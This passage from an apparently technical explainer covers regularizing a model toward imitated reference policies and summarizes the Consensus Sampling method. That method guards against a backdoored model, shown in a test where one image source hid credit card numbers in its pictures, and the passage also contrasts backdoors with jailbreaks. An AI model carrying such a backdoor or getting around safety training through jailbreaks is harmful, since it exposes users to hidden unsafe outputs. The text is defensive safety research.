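An imitated reference causes a different problem for the worst-case reading. The implicit adversary can make large cuts only to answers that the reference model rarely gives. If people would give an answer once in a billion times but the imitator gives it once in a thousand, the limit on the cut at β = 1 is 6.9 instead of 20.7. The adversary is therefore too weak on the answers that the imitator makes too likely.

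A developer could fix this by letting a second adversary choose the reference from a list after seeing the model. The adversary would pick the one from which the model had diverged most. The solution is again a geometric mean, with weights that minimize the highest value of the objective that any model can achieve.

In the three-answer example, suppose a second reference model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.2999 and 0.0001 to A, B and C, so it produces C one hundredth as often as the first. The table shows C's probability after training at β = 1.

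| Reference | Probability of C |
|---|---|
| First model alone | 11.9% |
| Average of the two | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 1.3% |
| Geometric mean, adversary's weights | 0.4% |
| Lower of the two probabilities, otherwise ask | 0.13% |
| Second model alone | 0.13% |

In the row with the lower probabilities, asking for help counts as a fourth answer with a reward of 0. The trained model then asks for help 0.7% of the time.

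All the cautious rows depend on the second model being right about C. A guarantee relative to the trusted policy holds only if the adversary's list includes that policy or a reference at least as strict about every answer. The imitator that asks for help needs a similar assumption.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that works with existing models and assumes only that some of them are safe. The method picks one of k models at random and samples an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are.

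In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture, and with R = 4 it never abstained. Long text is harder because even harmless models may assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, which would make the method abstain nearly always.

The models must also fail in different ways. Kalai and colleagues expect more protection against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safety training and often work on many models. The simple behaviours in Theorem 1 would probably be more like jailbreaks, because translating a program from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits, so a behaviour that is simple for one ideal imitator is nearly as simple for the rest.
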